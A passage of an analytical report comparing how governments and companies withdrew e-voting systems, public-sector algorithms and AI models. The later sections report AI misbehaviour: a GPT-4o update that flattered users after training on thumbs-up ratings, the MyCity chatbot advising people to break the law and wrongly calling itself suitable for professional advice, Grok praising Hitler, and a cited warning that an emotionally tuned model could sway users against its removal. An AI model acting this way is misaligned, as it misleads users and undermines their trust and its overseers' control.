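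The Swiss Federal Chancellery spent much of 2020 discussing new requirements with specialists in computing, cryptography and political science. That December the government set out terms for a restart. Trials would be limited and use only fully verifiable systems, security requirements would be more precise, and the federal government would commission its own examinations. The first of these examinations, published in April 2022, found that Swiss Post's system had improved significantly but still needed some substantial changes. New rules took effect that July. In March 2023 the government licensed the cantons of Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau to offer internet voting to part of their electorate, beginning with the vote of 18 June.

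Britain's Electoral Commission had also named conditions for resuming trials, but the British government never adopted them as a programme. The Swiss government wrote the conditions itself and paid for experts to check whether Swiss Post had met them. The licences it renewed in June 2025 run only until the vote of 6 June 2027, so the trials in those cantons will end unless it renews them again, whereas France's machines stay in use without a new decision.

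Publishing the code also exposed the flaw earlier than in the Netherlands, where activists had to borrow a machine that had been counting votes for years. But it made the failure public and embarrassing, which a company can avoid by keeping its code secret.

### Votes that nobody could open

On 8 March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 votes that citizens living abroad and voters with disabilities had cast over the internet. Officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code, but none worked, a government spokesman said in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The authorities said that Swiss Post's system was working and that the problem was the canton's access to it. The missing votes did not affect any result. After hearing of the problem, one voter abroad asked to vote another way and was told it was too late.

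The officials who were supposed to count these votes could not decrypt them. Mathematical verification can show that nobody has altered a vote, but it does not guarantee that anyone can read it. Switzerland still had paper voting, but these voters had no fallback once they had voted online.

Basel-Stadt suspended its trials until the end of 2026 and commissioned an outside analysis. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after police specialists found signs that raised "an initial suspicion of electoral fraud", Swissinfo reported. Nine months before the failure, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Ratschlag betreffend die Finanzierung des E-Voting-Testbetriebs in den Jahren 2027–2036* (2025) had set out a plan to extend internet voting to 30 per cent of the canton's voters.

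Franz Grüter, a member of parliament from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, called for an end to the whole project. But in April the Chancellery cleared St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau for the June vote, because they had reviewed their procedures and it considered a repeat very unlikely. The outside analysis was still under way, and in September the canton of Neuchâtel was waiting for its conclusions, according to the Canton de Neuchâtel's *Incident de Bâle-Ville* (2026). The Chancellery could hardly know how likely a repeat was before anyone had explained the cause, though it was reasonable not to stop other cantons over a fault in one canton's equipment.

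Switzerland thus reacted more strongly in 2019 to flaws that were not known to have affected any votes than in 2026 to the loss of 2,048 votes. This makes some sense, because one of the 2019 flaws could have let someone change votes undetected in a system intended for many cantons, whereas everyone in Basel knew at once which votes were missing and how many.

Internet voting has since expanded in Switzerland. Five cantons offered it on 29 November, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). Graubünden plans to offer it to about two thirds of its voters from February 2027. Geneva wants to rejoin the trials, with first votes possible from June 2027, according to Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Swiss Post's public hacking test in 2026 produced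 one high-risk finding and no critical ones.

Neuchâtel offered internet voting for the first time since 2019. Of those registered for it, 51 per cent voted online, compared with a turnout of 42 per cent in the canton. As in the British trials, the difference does not show that the technology raised turnout, because people who register in advance are probably more likely to vote anyway.

Basel-Stadt's trials were still suspended. Its government had agreed with one voter that it had violated her political rights, but she also wanted it to say whether officials had been careless. The Federal Supreme Court held that she had already received the finding she asked for, so it declared her appeal inadmissible and did not rule on whether officials had been careless.

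### Keeping the machines, with or without paper

Estonia has offered internet voting continuously since 2005. Voters identify themselves with an electronic identity card or a special SIM card. They can change their online vote until the voting period ends, which makes it harder to force or pay someone to vote a certain way. Election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have reported on five parliamentary elections and made many recommendations on secrecy, coercion and verifiability. Estonia followed some of these, but others proved difficult or involved a conflict between transparency and privacy. For example, voters who can check their own vote may share the checking data, which reveals how they voted.

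A voter asked Estonia's Supreme Court to annul the 2011 election because malicious software on people's computers could have changed their votes. The court found no evidence that this weakness had affected the result. Germany's court also let a past result stand, but it ruled on the machines' future use as well.

Brazil has used voting machines in every polling station since 2000 and keeps no paper record of individual votes. It introduced them because fraud with paper ballots was widespread and illiteracy was high. Voters enter a candidate's number on a keypad. *Electronic Voting Worldwide* reports general satisfaction and no known fraud, though without paper votes a recount could not reveal any. In 2021, more members of the lower house voted for a constitutional amendment to require printed votes than against it, but it fell well short of the three-fifths majority it needed.

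India adopted voting machines nationwide in 2004 and kept them when critics demanded a paper record. Since 2014 an added device has printed each vote on a paper slip that officials can count by hand. The dispute then moved to how many slips they should count, and in 2024 the Supreme Court refused to order a full count. India therefore repaired the system, but the value of the repair depends on how many slips officials check.

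Belgium began using voting machines in the 1990s and had clearer evidence of error than any of the four countries that cancelled electronic voting. In 2003 a candidate in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, was credited with over 4,000 extra votes, and in 2014 a software fault lost 2,240 votes. From 2015 some regions gave up their machines, while others replaced them with machines that produce a paper trail. Since the same errors led to both withdrawal and repair, evidence of a fault does not by itself determine which will follow.

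In the United States, states began moving away from paperless machines in the mid-2000s, and Russian interference in the 2016 election increased concern about them. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Georgia replaced its paperless machines with ones that print a ballot. When Donald Trump alleged fraud there, officials checked the electronic total by counting the printed ballots by hand, which would have been impossible with the old machines. The count confirmed that Joe Biden had won.

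### What the worldwide figures can support

*Electronic Voting Worldwide* also tries to explain statistically which countries adopt electronic voting. Its computer model takes a country's area, population, income, internet use and democracy score and predicts whether the country uses voting machines, internet voting or neither. The researchers trained the model on 80 per cent of countries and tested it on the rest.

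The best three-way model was right for 79.4 per cent of the test countries. Always answering "neither" would be right about 78 per cent of the time, because only 36 countries use either kind of electronic voting. The percentages fit a test on 34 countries, in which the model would have been right for 27 and always answering "neither" would be expected to be right for 26 or 27. The paper compares a simpler version of the model with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

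The survey also gives an accuracy of 93.7 per cent for a two-stage model that first predicts whether a country uses electronic voting and then which kind. This figure cannot be right, because the first stage is correct for only 76.5 per cent of countries and the second stage cannot correct its errors. The combined accuracy can therefore be 76.5 per cent at most.

Even a better model of this kind would be of little use for studying withdrawal, because it groups countries that never tried electronic voting with those that gave it up. Some of the classifications also overstate adoption. The survey lists Norway among the countries with internet voting for all citizens, although Norway put its national trials on hold after political disagreement.

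The survey's descriptions of individual countries give various reasons for abandoning voting machines. Peru stopped using them after 2018 because citizens saw them as a black box, political organisations distrusted them, and maintenance and storage were expensive. Pakistan legislated for machines in 2021 and reversed the decision a year later, after a change of government. Bangladesh gave them up because it could not get enough new equipment. Doubts about verifiability are therefore only one of several reasons for withdrawal, and a list of European cancellations makes that reason look more typical than it is.

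### What separates the outcomes

There are about a dozen countries and at least six possible factors, so no statistical method could determine how much each factor matters. Comparing pairs of countries can still rule out some simple explanations.

The legal standard is the best-supported explanation, but it covers only one route to withdrawal. It explains why Germany stopped using machines that France kept, but not the withdrawals in Ireland and Britain, where no court intervened, or in the Netherlands, where the law did not require that voters be able to verify the count.

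Organised critics were active in all four countries that cancelled electronic voting, but also in Switzerland, India and the United States, where it survived in some form, so their presence cannot explain why some governments withdrew a system and others repaired it. Critics do seem to affect whether a government acts at all, especially when they can examine the system, as Dutch activists could with a voting machine and researchers in Switzerland could with the source code.

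The share of voters who use voting machines does not predict whether a country keeps them. The Netherlands withdrew its machines even though most voters used them, while France kept machines that only a few of its voters used. Brazil and India have both voted entirely by machine for over twenty years. The size of the task plausibly discourages them from returning to paper, but this is a guess, because neither government has seriously tried.

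Every country that cancelled electronic voting had a working fallback, which makes withdrawal much easier and may be close to necessary for an orderly one. But a fallback clearly does not cause withdrawal, since France, Switzerland and Estonia had one too. It also matters which voters have one. The French and Swiss governments have been more willing to accept the risks of internet voting for citizens abroad, for whom paper is a poor substitute. Swiss voters abroad often receive their postal ballots too late, and France let citizens abroad vote for parliament by internet in 2022, although it has frozen its voting machines at home.

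An explanation based on ease of repair fits more of the cases. India, Georgia and some Belgian regions could add paper to their elections and keep using machines, and Switzerland could have its software rewritten. Repairs would have been expensive in the Netherlands and Ireland. But the decision also depends on how much a country values the repair. Germany could have bought machines with a paper trail but did not think them worth the money, and France has had the same option for years without taking it.

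Governments seem to repair a system when it solves a problem that paper does not. Brazil wanted to end fraud, India wanted to make voting easier for people who could not read, and Switzerland wanted to reach voters abroad. The Dutch and German towns mainly wanted to save work, and the British trials did little to raise turnout. But this explanation comes from the same cases it explains, and nobody has tested it on others.

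The evidence on whether distrust leads countries to withdraw voting machines is mixed. Paraguay dropped its paperless machines in 2008 after accusations of fraud and brought voting machines back in 2021, once trust had recovered. Peru's withdrawal also followed distrust. But most Dutch voters trusted their machines until they were withdrawn, and Brazil kept its machines through a bitter dispute about them. Withdrawal is probably more likely when the people with the power to decide on it distrust the machines, but there is too little evidence to show this.

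## Algorithms and AI tools that governments have withdrawn

Governments have withdrawn far more algorithms than voting systems. Most of these algorithms sorted people, for instance by how likely they were to commit benefit fraud or another offence. Some used AI, but many applied fixed rules or simple statistics. Some governments stopped a system only after it had visibly harmed people, while others stopped one because nobody could check it.

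### Two collections of cases

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. The researchers, from a group called the Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites until September 2020. They also studied 12 of the systems in detail and interviewed 23 people. Most systems had more than one recorded reason for ending:

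| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
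| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

Only 31 of the 61 cases were withdrawals of systems already in use. Public bodies dropped three systems during development and nine after a trial. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition in places where the police may never have used it. "Legal action" is also a broad category. In nine of its 19 cases, a city council had passed a ban. Of the ten court challenges identified, eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the authority gave up the system before the court could review it.

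The list has no category for systems that nobody could check, although this problem influenced some decisions. Los Angeles County tried a tool that scored families for the risk of child abuse, and dropped it because officials could not see how the variables affected the score. In Massachusetts, an official commission warned that defendants would struggle to challenge a risk score from a company's secret formula, which contributed to the state senate's decision not to use such scores for bail. Neither system was in general use yet, so officials could reject both without replacing anything.

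*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) also covers systems that survived. The researchers searched research papers and three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and chose 40 public and private systems that critics had wanted stopped. When the paper was written, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place, and the other 16 were still in use everywhere they had been introduced. The researchers built a timeline for each system and compared those that ended within days with those that took years.

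Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people, often without their knowledge. Stand-alone tools such as chatbots were easier to abandon than algorithms on which other procedures depended. In Arkansas, a court stopped an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, and officials then had to train human assessors in a hurry.

Withdrawals that courts or regulators enforced often took several years, and court cases were particularly slow. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement. Oregon, by contrast, decided to drop a tool for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after a critical news story.

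### SyRI: a system the court could not check

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI combined records from several public bodies about the residents of a chosen area and flagged people for investigation. Civil liberties organisations had sued the state.

The government refused to disclose SyRI's risk indicators or how it combined them, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It said the software only compared data and did not learn from it. The court said it could not verify this description, so it could not establish whether SyRI was AI.

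The judges ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify such a serious intrusion. They did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

The SyRI judgment is the closest parallel to Germany's judgment on voting machines, since neither court required evidence of a wrong result. But the German court treated public verifiability as a constitutional requirement of any election, while in the SyRI case the lack of verifiability mattered because the state was interfering with the right to private life and had to justify doing so. The SyRI judgment would therefore be much harder to use against an opaque system that handled no personal data. The Dutch minister likewise needed a legal ground other than verifiability to stop voting machines in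 2006, and used ballot secrecy.

Some accounts confuse SyRI with a different Dutch case. Johnson and colleagues write that the court stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted benefit fraud by thousands of poor residents. This sounds more like the childcare benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how the tax authority's algorithm flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. Confusing the two cases suggests that the court acted only after people had been harmed, although there were no victims when it stopped SyRI.

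The government remained interested in linking data after the judgment. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, campaigners were soon preparing to challenge a proposed successor that they called "Super-SyRI". The government also announced that public bodies would have to list their algorithms in a register and assess their effects on human rights before using them.

### Exam grades and Robodebt: two kinds of victim

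The fastest withdrawal took four days. England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula, not AI, to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The formula made each school's results resemble those of earlier years, so a strong pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a grade. When students received their A-level results on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. After protests, the government abandoned the formula on 17 August and gave students either their teacher's grade or the formula's, whichever was higher.

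Australia's Robodebt scheme was even simpler, but it lasted for nearly four years. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits and would receive a demand for repayment.

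Anyone who understood the rule could see this error without testing any software. The agency still made people prove they did not owe the money, often with payslips from years earlier. Redden and colleagues report that the scheme continued despite official reviews, press coverage and evidence that it was ruining people's lives. In November 2019 the government stopped basing debts on averaged income alone, days before the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid.

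Both systems had identifiable victims, so something else must explain why the exam formula was withdrawn faster than Robodebt. The formula affected a whole year group on the same morning, and students could compare their results with their teachers' predictions. Robodebt letters went out one at a time to people with little money, many of whom could not tell whether the claim was right. The English government also had a complete set of replacement grades on file, whereas the Australian government would have to give up money it expected to recover.

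### OxRec: seven years with the formulas swapped

OxRec is a Dutch probation tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within two years. It uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, and rates the risk as low, medium or high. Probation officers consider this estimate when they advise prosecutors and judges. Researchers at Oxford University developed the tool from data on Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch probation services have used it since 2018.

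In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the program code and found that the software had never worked correctly. According to its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the formulas for prisoners and for other people had been swapped, so the tool overestimated the risk for people who had not been in prison and underestimated it for prisoners. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 and ignored severe mental illness.

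The inspectorate ran the tool with and without the errors on every possible combination of answers. The errors changed the risk category for general reoffending in about 21 per cent of combinations, usually making it too low, and the category for violent reoffending in about 6 per cent. The proportions among real suspects may have been different, since some combinations are much more common than others.

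The probation services had published the formula, and the inspectorate praised their openness. The published formula was correct, but the software that officers used contained an error, so checking the formula alone would not have revealed it. Germany's sample tests of voting machines had the same weakness, because they could miss faults in the machines voters used.

Nobody had checked the software after an earlier warning. In 2020 a law professor, Gijs van Dijck, argued that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, and the minister responsible answered questions in Parliament about press reports on this (Dekker, 2020). The probation services decided that there was no discrimination and did not try to measure it. The inspectorate later found that two of the variables, income and neighbourhood score, could disadvantage people with a migration background.

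The probation services learned of the first findings in July 2025 but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026. The inspectorate had advised them to fix the errors quickly or suspend the tool, while acknowledging that suspending it could seriously disrupt their work. When members of Parliament asked why the services had not paused it sooner, the government replied that a pause would affect the daily work of many probation officers, according to Tweede Kamer records.

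By then the probation services had corrected the swapped formulas, so the pause was a response to wider doubts about the tool, including possible discrimination and the lack of regular checks. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's reply to the inspectorate, set conditions for resuming use of the tool, including a full check of the software. Until then, probation officers rely on a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague reviews their advice.

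An internal podcast had told officers that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. If so, the pause could make their advice worse, although OxRec was not very accurate either. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75 in Sweden but only 0.68 in the Netherlands.

Nobody can identify the people the errors harmed. The ministry says it is impossible to tell afterwards whether officers would have given different advice without them, because officers also used their own judgement. A rule requiring identified victims before withdrawal would have kept OxRec in use indefinitely.

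The government also kept three other tools, which estimate the risk posed by male sex offenders. The inspectorate had found no errors in their software, but nobody had tested two of them on Dutch offenders. The government kept these tools despite the lack of evidence that they worked, whereas the Irish commission had advised against using voting machines because of a similar lack of evidence.

OxRec may not count as AI, because it is a formula with fixed weights. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses it to examine where classical statistics ends and AI begins. But the inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system under EU law.

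### New York's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. On 29 March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash.

Reporters gathered the evidence by asking the chatbot test questions, and did not need access to its code or proof that a business had followed its advice. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems but kept the chatbot running, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot still answered yes when asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

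A year later the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) later found that the chatbot could refuse a question about business waste and answer the same question in detail on the next attempt. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also affect the answer.

The auditors and the city disagreed about how well it worked. In July and August 2025 users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71 per cent of the ratings were negative, while the city divided the negative ratings by all the questions and got about 2 per cent. Neither figure measures accuracy well, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating and users who left none may not have noticed a mistake. The city also claimed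 over 95 per cent accuracy. The auditors recalculated this using every question asked and got weekly figures for August of between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent.

A member of Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the earlier reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

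The withdrawal came 22 months after journalists published the evidence, and only once a new mayor faced a $12 billion budget gap. As in Ireland, cost explains the timing, but the chatbot was easy to cut because people already knew it did not work. The new mayor could also blame his predecessor, whereas the Irish minister had expected the opposition to attack him over the waste.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

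Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, an AI tool for screening welfare applications, before it went into general use. The tool was trained on past applications to identify new ones that needed further investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each application, and a city employee checked the ones it selected, according to the city's entry in the national algorithm register. The city knew about the earlier Dutch scandals and had set out to build a fair system, consulting outside experts and testing for bias.

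Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check ran from April to August 2023. The final evaluation, summarised on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, found that the tool seemed to work better than the existing method and wrongly selected fewer applicants. But the evaluation could not determine whether the tool discriminated. The city did not introduce it.

In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) treat the project as a failure and ask whether such programs can ever be fair. In an extract published by the Pulitzer Center, a critic says using the algorithm on real people raises "unfixable" problems. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, had been proud of the system and hoped it would make decisions less biased.

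Judging by the city's evaluation, the unanswered question of discrimination outweighed the apparent improvement in accuracy. The Irish commission took a similar approach to the burden of proof. Smart Check is better evidence than the British electronic voting trials that a government will sometimes give up a useful tool it cannot show to be safe, because those trials had found little benefit. But the existing method stayed in place, and nobody outside the city's welfare office had come to depend on the new one.

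### Speed and evidence compared

The six systems ended for different reasons and at very different speeds:

| System | Type | What led to the stop | Time taken | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Undisclosed | A court could not check it | About two years from lawsuit to judgment | Ordinary investigations |
| Exam grades | Statistics | Students received unexpectedly low grades | Four days from the results | Teachers' grades |
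| Robodebt | Simple arithmetic | A legal challenge to the debts | Nearly three years from the first public complaints | Other evidence of income |
| OxRec | Statistics, possibly AI | Inspectors found errors and poor oversight | Seven months from the first findings | Probation officers' judgement |
| MyCity chatbot | AI | Published tests, then a new mayor seeking savings | 22 months from the first report | The city's website |
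| Smart Check | AI | A trial could not rule out discrimination | A few months after the trial | The existing method |

Governments sometimes withdrew a system without identified victims. Only the exam grades and Robodebt had victims who could point to a particular wrong decision, and the exam grades were withdrawn the fastest and Robodebt the slowest. Visible harm puts pressure on a government, but how much depends on who the victims are and whether they can act together.

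The inability to check a system was enough on its own to end its use only in limited circumstances. In the SyRI case it made an intrusion into private life unlawful, and in Los Angeles County it stopped a tool that was still being tested. No government in these cases withdrew a working system merely because ordinary citizens could not understand it, which was the German court's objection to voting machines.

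More often, someone got enough access to a system to find a specific fault. Inspectors read OxRec's code and journalists put questions to the chatbot, much as Dutch activists had taken a voting machine apart. The voting cases took about as long as the slower withdrawals here. The Netherlands ended approval for its machines about a year after the activists' first report, and the German judgment came three and a half years after the election.

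Governments also rarely reopened decisions that a withdrawn system had already influenced, according to Johnson and colleagues, who describe the new exam grades as one of the few exceptions. Germany and the Netherlands likewise let earlier election results stand. But a wrongly rejected benefit claim or a harsher sentence may affect someone for much longer than a parliament's term.

A government can also pause a whole category of tools without finding a fault in each one. In September 2026, the NYC Mayor's Office announced what it called the nation's broadest moratorium on generative AI in schools (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Parents, teachers and most city council members had been asking for one.

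### What case records leave out

Neither collection shows how often governments withdraw faulty systems. Redden and colleagues recorded only systems that someone had stopped, and did not know how many remained in use. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems, of which 24 were abandoned, but they chose cases partly because there was enough public information about them. Their 60 per cent abandonment rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often critics succeed.

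A list of cancelled systems may miss many faulty ones. OxRec had been giving wrong estimates for two years when Redden and colleagues finished their search, but their list could not include it because it was still in use. If the inspectorate had not read the code, OxRec would still look like a success. Other authorities have not looked for such problems. Rotterdam said that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

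Some systems also stay in use after their faults become known. Johnson and colleagues describe two that were still in use when they wrote: a Spanish police tool that underestimated the danger to victims of domestic violence, and a Jordanian algorithm for allocating cash aid whose poverty indicators the government would not disclose. Their count can also overstate how complete a withdrawal was. They treat PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, as abandoned because some police forces dropped it, although dozens of American cities had contracts for it.

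Redden and colleagues searched news reports, so it is not surprising that critical media coverage was a factor in 24 of their 61 cases. Such a search is much less likely to find an agency that quietly lets a contract expire. The records therefore probably exaggerate the role of journalists and campaigners, and may miss many withdrawals that caused no dispute. They also depend on the reasons officials gave in public, and Johnson and colleagues found that few owners explained their decisions.

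A complete register of algorithms would let researchers compare the systems that governments withdrew with those they kept. New York City has published a yearly list of its agencies' algorithms for six years, but the list does not show which ones work. In July 2026 the city was still using a much-criticised tool that helps decide which child welfare cases to review, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). Officials did not answer when asked whether they had found any unsuitable uses of AI apart from the chatbot.

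New York City was due to open an office by June 2026 to assess AI tools and handle complaints, but a month later there was no sign of it. A state audit that August found that the city had carried out only part of the advice on AI oversight it received in 2023 (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

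## AI models withdrawn by their makers or on official orders

Most people use AI models over the internet, on computers the maker controls, and never hold a copy. The maker can therefore change or remove a model for everyone within hours, whereas the Irish government had to store thousands of voting machines for years. Companies have used this control to undo bad updates, retire old models and, in June 2026, obey an order from the US government. In the best-known cases, nobody gave the German court's reason for stopping voting machines, which was that ordinary people could not check the result.

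### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new version of its model GPT-4o over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

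OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was in place for about five days.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added a rating based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked useful alone had together weakened the main rating that kept flattery in check.

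Automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

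Asking users whether they liked the update was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people like being flattered. Voters in the British trials could not judge whether the count was accurate either. But sycophancy is visible in a model's answers, so people noticed it within days of the full release.

OpenAI promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements looked good. This puts more of the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model, much as the Irish commission did with voting machines. However, the Irish commission was independent of the department that had bought the machines, while OpenAI still judges its own evidence.

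### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it within days after paying customers protested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 13 per cent described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. Many users also objected to having no choice. One user, who had used the model in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

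On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February, because newer models now had its strengths and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage may also understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers but most likely based the figure on all users.

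OpenAI did not present the retirement of GPT-4o as a safety measure. However, Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company had earlier described less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

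Both studies cover a committed group, so they cannot show what most users thought. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and those Wu studied from 6,270, with an average of ten posts each. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, so Wu's percentages are approximate.

GPT-5 was an inadequate fallback for users who valued GPT-4o's manner, even if it was the more capable model, because they could not get that manner from it. Dutch voters who went back to paper, by contrast, could still do everything the voting machine had let them do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were making their own substitutes.

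Like Dutch voters' trust in their voting machines, this kind of attachment is weak evidence that the technology is safe to keep. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal.

### Grok and the Italian order on ChatGPT

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reported that xAI deleted posts and restricted Grok to replying with images. According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a faulty update went live late on 7 July and ran for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

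Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which had been added to the system prompt over the preceding weekend. xAI blamed old instructions that the update had brought back by mistake. On either account, the problem was in the text given to the model rather than its parameters, so xAI could correct it without training a new model.

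Turkey banned Grok at about the same time because it had insulted the country's president, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025). So the Turkish government objected to different posts from those that led xAI to act.

In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image function after users had turned ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The company first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Elsewhere it continued to answer questions, because X had restricted only the image function.

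At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to pause its processing of the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not tell ChatGPT's users how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, and did nothing to keep young children out. It also objected that ChatGPT could give false information about people. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

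In April the authority required OpenAI to publish clear information about data use, let people object to it, and add an age check, among other things. OpenAI made changes to meet these conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April after a pause of about four weeks. The Italian complaint was partly about a lack of transparency over what happened to people's data. OpenAI did not have to give anyone a way to verify ChatGPT's answers.

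### A model withheld because of what it could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations received access.

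Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and its maintainers had already repaired it. Such evidence is easier to check than a vote count because a program's maintainers can confirm that a reported flaw exists.

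Anthropic had also taken the unusual precaution of spending 24 hours checking whether an early version of Mythos Preview might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. In the system card, a technical report on the model, the company said its general safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. It judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but admitted that its judgements of what models can do depend increasingly on subjective impressions.

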